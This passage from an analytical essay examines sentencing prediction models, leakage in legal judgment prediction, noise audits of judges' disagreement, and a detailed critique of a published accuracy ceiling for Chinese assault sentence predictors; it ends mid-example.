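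Outside China, Rodger, Lensen and Betkier published a predictor for New Zealand assault cases in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022). Its error was 11.76 months and its R squared was 0.52, so its squared error was about half of what guessing the average sentence would give. An error of 11.76 months would be more than a third of China's 30-month range for minor injuries. These figures can't show which country's predictor is better, because R squared and RA both change with the spread of sentences, which may differ between the two countries.

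### Leakage

These scores also depend on what information the researchers gave the model. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% of them did what they set out to do, predict court decisions. A common fault was leakage, in which researchers took the "facts" from the final judgment, which the court writes when it already knows the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride argue that this has made the task look nearly solved, and urge researchers to use data available at the time of the prediction and to decide who the prediction is for.

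*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) measured the effect on claims in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Annotators marked the claims whose description of the facts revealed the result. All but one of the standard models did substantially better on the marked claims than on the others.

The exception, a model that looks only at single words and so cannot recognise a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed", did no better on the marked claims. If those claims had simply been easier, it should have improved on them too, so its result supports the explanation that the other models were picking up the giveaway phrases. The tribunal study was about who won a claim, and the size of the effect may be different for the length of a criminal sentence.

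The clearest leak in the sentencing studies is the "probation" feature, which reveals the 36-month term of any serious-injury defendant whose sentence the court suspended. Dai and colleagues give no scores for a model without it, so its contribution to the 95.25% is unknown.

Features taken from the court's reasoning are harder to judge. Jin and colleagues use them deliberately, because only the judgment shows which disputed claims the court accepted. This argument works for a judge who has settled the facts and wants to check a draft sentence, but not for a defence lawyer before trial.

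Some leakage may remain even for the judge. Judges choose which facts to write down, and one who has decided on a short sentence has a reason to list every mitigating fact, while a stricter colleague with the same file might leave out the weaker ones. The list would then partly reflect the judge's own severity. A model trained on such lists would seem to predict sentences better than the facts allow, and judges would seem to disagree less than they do. No one has measured how often this happens in Chinese judgments.

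A language model's original training may also expose it to the answers, because developers train general-purpose models on enormous collections of online text, which may include the published judgments whose sentences the model has to predict. Hu and colleagues kept their own training and test cases strictly apart, but they had no control over the text previously used to train the base models.

Testing models on pending cases would remove most of these doubts. Researchers could give a model the indictment, record its prediction and wait for the court to decide. The scores from Jin and colleagues and from Dai and colleagues all come from already published judgments.

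## How much judges differ on similar cases

A published judgment doesn't show what another judge would have decided in the same case. Researchers can find out by running a noise audit, in which many judges sentence from the same case file. They can also compare judges in courthouses that assign cases at random, since each judge there should receive a similar mix of cases over time.

### Many judges, one file

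*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) had fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentence the same defendants on paper in the spring of 1974. Each week the judges received five presentence reports, the background files that probation officers write for the sentencing judge, for a total of thirty. The first twenty were real reports from the judges' own region, with names, places and dates altered. Probation officers had picked cases that judges would not find unusual, and no judge received a defendant he or she had actually sentenced.

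The table shows the prison terms for five of these cases. Between 45 and 48 judges gave usable answers for each case, so the twelfth harshest and twelfth most lenient sentences are roughly the cutoffs for the top and bottom quarters.

| Offence | Harshest | 12th harshest | Median | 12th most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
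| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Selling narcotics | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Tax offence | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Counterfeiting | 18 months | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

A few eccentric judges could not have produced this spread. In the bank robbery, a quarter of the judges gave 15 years or more and another quarter gave 7½ or less. A model that predicted the median of 10 years would have missed half of the sentences by at least a third of their length. The judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison in 16 of the 20 cases, and in 12 even when the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case are ignored.

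Partridge and Eldridge then asked whether the spread came from some judges being harsh and others soft. They ranked the sentences in 13 of the cases from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient). Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three places of the midpoint, 25.5. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. One of them gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. Only two judges were consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient.

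Level noise, the difference between judges in average severity, explains little of the disagreement in this audit. Most of the disagreement is pattern noise, meaning that judges differ in which cases they treat severely. This may include some occasion noise, which the audit can't separate out because each judge saw each case only once. Partridge and Eldridge point out that every judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all 13 sentences, but there would have to be many different explanations.

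Judges who had served for more than five years disagreed with one another about as widely as those who had served for less than three. Geography also explained little of the disagreement, as judges within one district differed far more than the districts differed from one another.

The last ten reports were meant to identify particular facts that divided the judges. Each came in two versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or was addicted to heroin, and half the judges received each version. If judges disagreed mainly because they treated addiction differently, a rule about addiction would make sentences more uniform. Partridge and Eldridge found no promising rule of this kind, with a possible exception for special sentences available to young offenders. However, there were so few judges that the two groups generally had to differ by around 40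 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant.

The obvious weakness of the design is that the sentences would not be carried out. A few judges gave unlawful sentences, which suggests that they took less care than they would have in court. To check whether unfamiliarity widened the spread of sentences, Partridge and Eldridge looked only at long-serving judges and at eight common types of offence. The spread was much the same.

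Parole makes the announced sentences harder to compare, because prisoners in 1974 usually left before the end of their terms, and a judge who expected early release might announce a longer sentence to compensate. In the extortion case, the terms ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time before the defendant could first seek parole ranged only from 1 year to 6 years and 8 months. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long the defendant would really serve.

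### Sixteen offenders on cards

The next large audit allowed for parole by asking judges how long each offender should actually serve. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, sent interviewers to 264 federal judges across the United States in the autumn of 1979 and analysed the answers of 208. Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters, from cards that each listed seven facts. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no record, who had followed others' lead, pleaded guilty and taken less than $1,000 in a robbery that seriously injured a victim.

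The average sentence across all 16 cases was seven years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) report in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* that two randomly chosen judges sentencing the same offender differed by more than three and a half years on average, which is over half the average sentence. In one case the judges' average was 1.1 years, but one judge chose 15 years.

Because every judge sentenced every offender, Clancy and colleagues could divide up the variation in prison terms. (The shares are of variance, the average squared distance from the mean.)

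| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Differences between judges in average severity | 21% |
| Interactions, mainly judges reacting differently to particular cases | 34% |

The 21% is level noise. Clancy and colleagues describe the 34% as a mixture, because it could also include the effects of facts that matter more in combination, such as a guilty plea that helps an accomplice more than a ringleader. But their arithmetic seems to rule this out. The row for cases has 15 degrees of freedom, the number of separate comparisons needed to describe every difference between 16 case averages. The 45% therefore already includes anything that all the judges did in common, including how they combined the facts. The 34% must then be variation from judge to judge, which brings noise to 55% of the total. That is more than the 45% due to differences between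 cases, such as those between a first-time fraudster and an armed robber with four convictions.

Clancy and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the 34% to six facts on the cards. The largest part, 11.7 percentage points, came from judges disagreeing about how much longer sentences should be for bank robbery than for fraud. The gap averaged 66 months, but it was much wider for some judges than for others. Disagreement about criminal records added 4.8 points. The remaining third could come from judges' reactions to combinations of facts or from occasion noise, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

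The interviewers also asked what each judge wanted a sentence to achieve. In most of the cases, no majority of judges agreed on a purpose. Judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public tended to give the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him tended to give the shortest. The judges named their purposes after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a purpose to justify the sentence.

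Some of the level noise was predictable. Among the 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions, region and opinions accounted for about 40% of the differences in average prison term. Judges in the South and judges who called themselves conservative gave heavier sentences.

A real case file holds far more than seven facts. Judges who have to imagine the rest may picture different offenders, which would look like disagreement about punishment. Clancy and colleagues reply that earlier research found that sentencing decisions rest on about five factors, but they also warn that their figures indicate the degree of disagreement and do not measure it in real courts. Kahneman and Sibony go much further and say that noise in real courtrooms is "surely only worse" because real cases are more complicated. That doesn't follow, because a real case also comes with lawyers' arguments and often a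 plea bargain, and either could pull two judges towards the same sentence.

### An exam with a hundred-page file

Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, analysed sentencing judgments that 232 candidates for the judiciary in Poland wrote in a government exam. All the candidates worked from the same court file, so the exam served as an unintended noise audit, a test of how much judgments of the same case vary. The file was more than 100 pages long, the candidates had 390 minutes, and their careers depended on the result, so it would be difficult to dismiss their sentences as hasty answers to a short case summary.

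The candidates still disagreed. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% a prison term to be served and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would choose different types of punishment about 60% of the time. Candidates who chose the same type often disagreed on the amount, and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. For theft, some candidates would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of about six Big Macs, while others chose four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

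A model that outputs only a number of months would miss much of this disagreement. The choice between a fine, community service, a suspended term and immediate prison matters greatly to the defendant, but Chinese sentence predictors are evaluated only on the length of the term.

The exam candidates were at the start of their careers and had not yet learned what sentences colleagues usually give for a burglary or what an appeal court will overturn. The 1974 results from American judges suggest that experience may not make sentences much more consistent, but those judges worked in a different legal system, and even the newest of them were already sitting judges. Exam candidates also have a reason to write what they think the examiners want, which might make their sentences more alike. Because everyone wrote about the same file, the results cannot show whether a candidate who was harsh on it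 would be harsh in general.

### Judges who receive their cases by lot

Many American federal courthouses assign criminal cases to judges at random. Clerks have used shuffled cards, sealed envelopes in a spinning drum and, since the 1990s, software. If two judges in one courthouse each receive a few hundred cases this way, their cases should be similar on average, so a lasting difference between their average sentences must come from the judges. Researchers can therefore compare judges using real sentences instead of hypothetical cases.

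Anderson and colleagues used 77,201 cases, filed in 26 court offices between July 1981 and December 1993, to test whether the federal sentencing guidelines had made judges' sentences more alike. The guidelines took effect in November 1987. The researchers interviewed court clerks about case assignment and dropped offices where the mix of offences differed too much between judges for assignment to have been random. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because clerks assign cases at random before the outcome is known, and some judges might convict more often than others.

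Comparing judges' raw average sentences would exaggerate the differences between them. A judge in the sample had about 80 cases over two years, and sentences ranged from zero to 45 years, so a few long sentences could make an ordinary judge look harsh. In 1986–87 the raw averages of two typical judges in the same office differed by 31% of the overall mean. When Anderson and colleagues simulated identical judges, chance alone produced a gap of 24%.

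They therefore built a statistical model that estimates each judge's severity and allows for how far a judge's average sentence can drift by chance. The model's estimate of the real gap was about 17%, or 4.9 months on a mean sentence of 29 months. Subtracting the chance gap from the raw one leaves about 7%, which is too low because chance adds less when judges really do differ. Another correction they tried gives about 23%. The exact figure therefore depends considerably on the method, but the raw and modelled estimates moved similarly over time.

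After the guidelines, the gap between judges fell to about 11%. Sentences had become longer, so in months the gap fell only from 4.9 to 3.9. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges from one period to the next, the gap fell from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%.

The guidelines may not have caused all of the fall. In 1986 Congress had introduced long mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences, which also limited judges' choices. The guidelines covered only crimes committed after they took effect, so they governed only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, yet most of the fall had already happened by then. Anderson and colleagues also note that the guidelines did nothing about differences between prosecutors. One prosecutor might bring a charge with a ten-year minimum where another would bring one with a five-year minimum. If two judges then impose the minimum, they look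 consistent, although the defendants' sentences differ by five years.

Before the guidelines, a judge's severity was fairly stable. The correlation between judges' estimated severity in one two-year period and the next was 0.70 to 0.75, where 1 would mean the judges kept the same relative positions. A predictor given the judge's name and past sentences could have used this stability. The estimates after 1987 are too imprecise to show whether that would still have worked.

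The trend reversed after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and again relied on random assignment. Yang found that the differences between judges had doubled since the change. This is good evidence that rules can reduce level noise, because the differences shrank when the rules tightened and grew when they loosened.

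More discretion can also let in bias, which is separate from inconsistency. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found that after 2005 black defendants received two months more in prison than comparable white defendants. But a study described in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) followed cases from arrest, allowed for existing trends, and found no evidence that racial disparity had grown. A bias that all judges shared equally would not appear in a comparison between judges.

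TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations* makes a less careful comparison. It uses federal records obtained through lawsuits to compare judges' median drug sentences within the same district, and reports large differences despite the guidelines. One of its examples is the Northern District of Texas, which includes both Dallas and Fort Worth. Judges in different cities may see different kinds of drug cases, so a gap between their medians may not mean that one sentences more harshly. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues compared judges only within the same office.

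### What averages conceal

Studies that randomly assign cases to judges can miss some of the noise because they compare averages, and disagreements about individual cases can cancel out in an average. Suppose two judges each have a caseload that is half repeat offenders and half people who attacked a stranger. If one judge is harsher on the repeat offenders and the other is equally harsher on those who attacked a stranger, their average sentences could be the same.

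| Type of defendant | Judge C (months) | Judge D (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat offender | 60 | 40 |
| Attacked a stranger | 40 | 60 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** |

Each defendant's sentence differs by 20 months depending on which judge is assigned, but the two judges' averages are identical, so a study of the whole caseload would find no disparity. Occasion noise disappears in the same way, since a judge's good and bad days even out over hundreds of cases. Such a study therefore detects mainly level noise. Researchers could compare judges separately for each type of offence, but that leaves fewer cases per judge, and Anderson and colleagues found their method unreliable with fewer than 30.

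The 1974 audit suggests that this omission matters in practice, because most of those judges were close to the middle on average but far from it in particular cases. Clancy and colleagues' audit gives a rough idea of the size of the omission. Level noise made up 21 of the 55 points of noise variance, so total noise, measured in months, was about 1.6 times level noise (the square root of 55/21). If the same ratio held in real courts, the 17% gap of 1986–87 would become about 27%, and the 11% gap under the guidelines about 18%.

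Even after this adjustment, the real courts look much less noisy than the audit. The average gap between two judges in the audit was half the average sentence, or about 31% if only the level noise counts, against 17% in the real caseloads. Some of the difference may come from geography, because the audit compared judges from all over the country, while Anderson and colleagues compared judges in the same office, who may have picked up each other's habits. Mandatory minimums were also beginning to apply by 1986–87, and bargaining between prosecutors and defence lawyers may leave the judge less to decide. Judges may also vary more when they sentence a hypothetical defendant described on a card. The audits probably overstate the noise in court and the caseload studies certainly leave some out, so the true figure for federal judges in the 1980s probably lies between their estimates.

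The judge's share of the variation looks far smaller in real courts than in audits. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback compared 42 judges before and after the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues report that, in this comparison, the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.08% in 1994–95, compared with 21% in Clancy and colleagues' audit. The judge's share is bound to be small in real caseloads because they range from dismissed charges to decades in prison. Anderson and colleagues argue that the size of the gap between judges matters more than the share. If a defendant gets five extra months because of which judge was assigned, those months are just as long however much other defendants' crimes vary.

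### Comparing cases that only look alike

Where courts do not assign cases to judges at random, researchers often group cases with similar recorded facts and treat the remaining variation in sentences as disagreement between judges. Anderson and colleagues object that some of this variation comes from facts missing from the data, such as whether a robber apologized.

They have a second objection to a 1991 evaluation by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which grouped cases by the factors in its own guidelines and found that disparity had fallen. Judges who follow the guidelines will look more consistent when the guidelines also decide which cases count as similar. The finding shows that judges complied, but not whether the cases in each group were alike. Wang's analysis of Chinese assault judgments, which found starting points and baselines close to the official rules, is also mainly evidence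 of compliance. Measuring how far two Chinese judges would differ on the same case would require giving both the same file or comparing judges who are randomly assigned their cases.

The American and Polish figures cannot fill that gap. The sentences in the 1974 bank robbery spanned 13 years, more than five times the 30-month width of the Chinese range for a minor injury. Chinese judges who stay inside the range cannot disagree by that much, but one judge's sentence can still be twice as long as another's, such as 12 months instead of 6.

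### The same judge on another day

The best-known evidence for occasion noise comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero just before a meal break, then rose again after the break. The researchers suggested that tired boards fall back on the safe choice of keeping the prisoner in prison, and that rest restores their willingness to take a risk. People now call this pattern the hungry judge effect.

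The inference assumes that the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged that assumption within months, after talking to lawyers, a judge and other staff. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and lawyers with several clients could choose the order in which to present them. If unrepresented prisoners have weaker cases, or present them less well, the approval rate will fall towards the end of each session even if the board stays alert.

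Andreas Glöckner used simulations in 2016 to offer another explanation, which is that favourable decisions take longer than refusals. If a refusal takes 10 minutes, an approval takes 30, and 15 minutes remain before lunch, a board that can roughly guess a case's length will start a short one and leave the long one until after the meal. The last decision before lunch will then nearly always be a refusal, and the first one afterwards will often be an approval, even if hunger has no effect. Glöckner concluded that scheduling could account for at least part of the pattern.

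The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued that a drop from 65% to almost nothing is impossibly large for a psychological effect of this kind. If hunger affected professional decision-makers this much, people would have noticed severe disruption every day before lunch, in hospitals and on the roads as well as in courts. Later research has also found that some kinds of legal decision become more lenient further down the list of cases, the opposite of what tiredness is supposed to cause.

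Mood and fatigue may still affect judges. Kahneman and Sibony describe the effects of mood, fatigue and even the weather on judges' decisions as modest but detectable, which is much easier to believe than the figures from the Israeli parole study. That study is poor evidence for how large occasion noise is. It also concerned yes-or-no decisions about release, so even if fatigue made the board more cautious, it would not necessarily lead judges to impose longer sentences.

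A judge's own inconsistency could be measured directly by having the judge sentence the same case twice, some time apart. Both American audits deliberately left this out. Partridge and Eldridge excluded differences within one judge from their definition of disparity, and Clancy and colleagues noted that ignoring these differences probably made their estimate of disparity too low. In a repeat test, a judge who recognised the case and remembered the earlier answer would look more consistent than he or she really is. Short descriptions mixed in with many others might go unrecognised, but a file of over 100 pages, like the one in the Polish exam, would be hard to forget.

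## How the accuracy ceiling is calculated

Jin and colleagues estimated the noise from their 4,305 published judgments, rather than by asking several judges to sentence from the same file, as the noise audits did. They then calculated the highest relative accuracy (RA) a predictor could reach given that noise. RA is one minus the average error, with each error measured as a fraction of the actual sentence. This ceiling is 83.61% for minor injuries and 95.13% for serious ones.

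The ceiling is one of three results about accuracy in their paper, and the three are easy to confuse.

| Result | Predictors it covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.9 | Their own method, which adjusts its weights after each case | A minimum long-run accuracy, with an unspecified constant and so no percentage |
| Proposition A.5 | Every predictor that stays within the statutory range | Accuracy remains below some limit under 100%, but the proposition doesn't give the limit |
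| Theorem 2.11 | The legal formula with the true weights | A percentage, the ceiling |

### The error that remains when the weights are known

The calculation starts with an ideal forecaster who knows how much weight courts give to every factor. For the man whose total under the formula was 38.4 months, in a serious-injury case with a range of 36 to 120 months, the court's sentence is 38.4 plus noise, and any result outside the range is moved to the nearest limit. The forecaster can't know the noise in advance, so it predicts 38.4.

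Suppose for simplicity that the noise has five possible values, all equally likely.

| Noise (months) | Total | Court's sentence | Error of predicting 38.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 26.4 | 36 | 2.4 |
| −6 | 32.4 | 36 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0 |
| +6 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 6 |
| +12 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 12 |
| **Average** | **38.4** | **41.0** | **4.6** |

Without the legal minimum, the errors would be 12, 6, 0, 6 and 12, an average of 7.2 months. The minimum removes more than a third of the expected error, because the court can't impose a sentence more than 2.4 months below the prediction.

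Real noise can take any value, and Jin and colleagues fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero to it. Its variance is 11.70 for minor injuries and 84.13 for serious ones, so the standard deviations, which are the square roots, are 3.42 and 9.17 months. The average size of normal noise, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. That makes 2.73 months for minor injuries and 7.32 for serious ones before clipping.

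To allow for clipping, let σ be the standard deviation, m the formula's total, and L and U the lower and upper legal limits. If m lies between the limits,

expected error = h(m − L) + h(U − m)

h(d) = σ × [φ(0) − φ(d/σ)] + d × [1 − Φ(d/σ)]

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point. The function h gives the average error on one side of the prediction when the legal limit on that side is d months away. For the man in the example, the lower limit is 2.4 months below the prediction and the upper limit is 81.6 months above it. The two sides contribute 1.1 and 3.7 months, so the expected error is 4.7 months, close to the figure in the table.

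The last step is to divide the expected error in each case by the sentence the court imposed, and average over all the cases:

ceiling = 1 − average of (expected error / actual sentence)

If the court gave the man 48 months, his case would contribute 4.7/48, or about 10%, to that average.

In any one case the noise may be much larger or smaller than expected. Jin and colleagues use a theorem about long random series to show that these differences average out, without assuming that cases are independent or that the mix of cases stays the same. Luck still matters in a short series. If sentences were all around 17 months, the ideal forecaster's score on 400 minor-injury cases would typically be about 0.6 points above or below its long-run value. A predictor could therefore score above the ceiling on a small test set without disproving it.

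### Why no predictor reaches 100%

Proposition A.5 needs much less than this. Its proof is by contradiction. Suppose some predictor's RA did approach 100% over a long series of cases. The formula caps every sentence, at three years for minor injuries and ten for serious ones, so the errors in months would have to shrink towards zero in almost every case. But the noise can take any value, so the court's sentence in each case could be any of a range of numbers. Whatever number the predictor gives, its expected error is at least some fixed positive amount, so the errors can't all shrink to zero.

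This argument holds for neural networks and language models as well as for the legal formula, but it would also hold if the limit were 99.9%. Finding out whether a score of 90% leaves room for improvement requires the number from Theorem 2.11, which depends on the formula, the fitted noise and the mix of cases.

### Checking the two percentages

Jin and colleagues publish the noise variances and the ceilings but none of the intermediate figures, such as the average expected error or the share of sentences at the legal minimum. Readers can still check the ceilings roughly by working backwards.

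For minor injuries, a ceiling of 83.61% means an average relative error of 16.39%. The expected error of 2.73 months is 16.39% of 16.7 months, which is a plausible typical sentence in a range of 6 to 36 months, so the ceiling is at least consistent with its inputs. The 16.7 is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to short sentences, so the ordinary average would be somewhat higher. Clipping changes little here unless many totals are close to six months. At a total of 12 months, for example, it reduces the expected error only from 2.73 months to 2.67.

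The ceiling depends on the mix of cases. If every defendant had a total of 12 months, the same noise would give a ceiling of about 76%.

The same check seems to fail for serious injuries. The ceiling of 95.13% leaves an average relative error of 4.87%. An error of 7.32 months is 4.87% of 150 months, but the range for serious injuries ends at 120 months. Clipping must therefore remove much of the noise, and the next table shows where it could.

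| Formula's total (months) | Prediction after clipping | Expected error (months) | Error as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 27 | 36 | 0.8 | 2.2% |
| 36 | 36 | 3.7 | 10.2% |
| 45 | 45 | 6.5 | 14.5% |
| 60 | 60 | 7.3 | 12.2% |
| 90 | 90 | 7.3 | 8.1% |

A total of 27 months is about one standard deviation below the 36-month minimum, so the court will give exactly 36 months unless the noise adds more than nine, which happens in about one case in six. The expected error is only 0.8 months, even though the noise is as large as in any other serious case.

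The average relative error can be as low as 4.87% only if a large share of the serious cases have totals well below 36 months. The only other totals with such small errors are within a few months of the ten-year maximum, and probably few of these defendants come that close. If a third of the defendants had totals of 60 months and the rest had totals between 18 and 27, the ceiling would be between 94.5% and 95.8%. The published figure is therefore possible, but only if the legal minimum decides most of the sentences.

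The accuracy ceiling is higher for serious injuries (95%) than for minor ones (84%), even though the fitted noise in judges' decisions is nearly three times as large for serious injuries. Sentences for serious injuries are longer, so each month of error counts for less. The legal minimum also hides much of the disagreement between judges. For example, two judges who would have chosen 20 months and 34 months must both impose 36.

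When the ceiling is high for this reason, a predictor also needs less skill to score well. In the invented caseload above, a program that answered "36 months" to every case would score about 86%. LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 86.41% on the real serious-injury cases. The match may be a coincidence, but it is another reason to check what a constant guess would score on those cases.

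The calculation also assumes that courts never sentence below the minimum. When a court lawfully does so, the ceiling does not account for the resulting error.

### Whether it is the best possible score

Jin and colleagues call the ceiling a "best possible upper bound" on RA. To justify this, they have to show that no other prediction would do better than the value the formula gives, and their proof takes a shortcut at this step.

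The proof uses the fact that the guess with the smallest average error in months is the median, the value with half of the outcomes on either side. If more than half of the possible sentences are longer than a guess, raising the guess by a month reduces the average error, because the guess gets closer to more sentences than it gets further from. If more than half are shorter, lowering the guess reduces the error. Noise centred on zero is as likely to raise a sentence as to lower it, so the median sentence is the formula's value after clipping.

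That is enough for errors in months, but RA divides each error by the actual sentence. The proof treats this sentence as a "known and fixed" weight, as if the forecaster had it in advance. The lemma about medians comes from Zheng and Guo's *L1-Based Adaptive Identification with Saturated Observations* (2024), which allows weights only if they are known before the outcome. When they applied their method to 171,666 minor-injury and 24,503 serious-injury cases, they met that condition by weighting each error by one over the predicted sentence, but they then scored the results by one over the actual sentence, which isn't known beforehand.

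A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a court is equally likely to give a defendant 6, 12 or 24 months.

| Guess (months) | Error if 6 | Error if 12 | Error if 24 | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 58.3% |
| 12 (the median) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 24 | 300% | 100% | 0% | −33.3% |

Guessing 6 scores more than eight points higher than guessing the median. Low guesses also scored better on RA in the earlier example of sentences split between 6 and 12 months.

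Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general rule that the best guess is the median of the outcomes when each is weighted by its probability divided by its value. In the example, the weights for 6, 12 and 24 months are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The 6-month sentence has four-sevenths of the total weight, which is more than half, so the best guess is 6 months. According to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), this reweighted median never exceeds the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower.

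A model learning from past cases can weight each error by one over the actual sentence, because those sentences are already known. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) show that finding the best model under percentage error is equivalent to minimising absolute error with these weights. But a model trained this way learns to predict the reweighted median, because the weights change which guess is best. Jin and colleagues' proof leaves out that change.

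Gneiting simulated the daily value of a volatile asset over 100,000 days and compared three forecasters: one who knew the process that generated the data and predicted the true average for each day, one who always predicted 5, and one who always predicted 0.05. On percentage error, the forecaster who always predicted 0.05 did about 18 times better than the one who knew the process. This happened because the asset's value could fall almost to zero, where even a small overestimate is a huge percentage error. In the formula, assault sentences can't fall near zero because the law keeps them between 6 and 36 months, and the noise is modest compared with the sentences.

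For a minor-injury case with a total of 12 months, the best guess under RA is about 11 months, which scores about one point more than a guess of 12. The advantage is a tenth of a point when the total is 24 months, and between one and two tenths for the man with a total of 38.4 months.

The ceiling formula multiplies the average error by the average of one over the sentence, as if the two were unrelated. But the noise that causes the error also changes the sentence. As a result, the formula doesn't give the exact score of any prediction, including the one it is supposed to describe. In the example of 6, 12 and 24 months, it gives 41.7%, but guessing 12 months scores 50%. The next table compares the figures at the noise levels that Jin and colleagues fitted.

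| Case | Ceiling formula | Score from predicting the formula's total | Score of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury, total of 12 months | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% (guessing 11.0) |
| Minor injury, total of 24 months | 88.4% | 88.1% | 88.2% (guessing 23.5) |
| Serious injury, total of 38.4 months | 88.2% | 89.6% | 89.7% (guessing 37.2) |

For minor injuries, the ceiling formula is slightly too high. The forecaster's error is divided by the actual sentence, so it counts for more when the court gives a shorter sentence than expected, and the formula accounts for only part of this effect. In the 12-month case, the formula overstates the score for guessing 12 months by about as much as a better guess would improve it, so the shortcut's two errors almost cancel out.

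The formula sets the ceiling too low for serious-injury cases near the legal minimum. The court can't go far below the prediction, so large errors occur only when the sentence is long, and there they count for less. In such a case, a forecaster who knew the true weights could beat the calculated ceiling by more than a point.

These gaps are at most about a point and a half, so the two published ceilings are reasonable estimates under the paper's assumptions. But they are not strict upper limits, and the digits after the decimal point mean little.

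### How close the predictors came

Jin and colleagues describe their formula's accuracy as "not far from" the ceiling. LightGBM, a standard method, scored 76.19% on minor injuries and 86.41% on serious ones. The formula beat the best standard method by 1.3 and 3.98 points respectively, so it must have scored at least 77.5% and 90.4%. It was therefore at most about 6 points below the ceiling for minor injuries and 5 points below for serious ones.

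A ceiling applies only to the measure and the set of cases for which it was calculated. The hybrid model of Dai and colleagues scored 86.66% for minor injuries and 95.25% for serious ones. These scores are higher than both ceilings, but they are for RA with discretion, and the allowance for small errors raises the ceiling as well as the scores. For example, in a minor-injury case with a total of 17 months and the noise that Jin and colleagues fitted, predicting 17 would score about 82% on plain RA and about 89% with the allowance. On that measure, 86.66% would be below the limit, although the two teams' cases also differ.

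The ceiling depends far more on the noise variance than on whether the guess is the median or slightly lower. Zheng and Guo use a variance of 25 for both grades of injury in their experiments, and so does *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, the paper on the hybrid. The training required an assumed value, and neither paper derives a ceiling from it. If the variance for minor injuries in Jin and colleagues' data were 25 instead of 11.70, the average noise would be 4.0 months instead of 2.7. With the same typical sentence of 16.7 months, the ceiling would drop from about 84% to about 76%, before any allowance for clipping.

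LightGBM's 76.19% would then already be at the ceiling, and the legal formula would be above it. With the fitted variance of 11.70, accuracy could still rise by about six percentage points. How close predictors appear to be to their limit therefore depends on the noise estimate. Jin and colleagues report the fitted curves but not how they separated the noise from the formula's own errors, or how they measured it in cases where the legal minimum had fixed the sentence.

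## Whether the noise is really irreducible

The ceilings of 83.61% for minor injuries and 95.13% for serious ones depend on the noise variances Jin and colleagues fitted, which were 11.70 and 84.13 respectively. Part of that variance may come from facts that nobody recorded, and a researcher with better data could predict that part.

### Splitting the remainder

Take all the cases that have the same recorded facts. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, divides the variance of their sentences into three parts:

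variance of sentences = variance from missing facts + variance between judges + variance within each judge

The first part is how much the average sentence changes with the unrecorded facts. The second is the disagreement between judges who know all the same facts, which combines level noise and pattern noise. The third is occasion noise.

In an invented example, the victim struck first in half of the fights that led to a case, but the dataset doesn't show who struck first. Two judges share the cases equally, and each is a little harsher on bad days, which are half of all days.

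| Who struck first | Judge | Good day (months) | Bad day (months) | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | F | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Victim | G | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Defendant | F | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Defendant | G | 19 | 21 | 20 |

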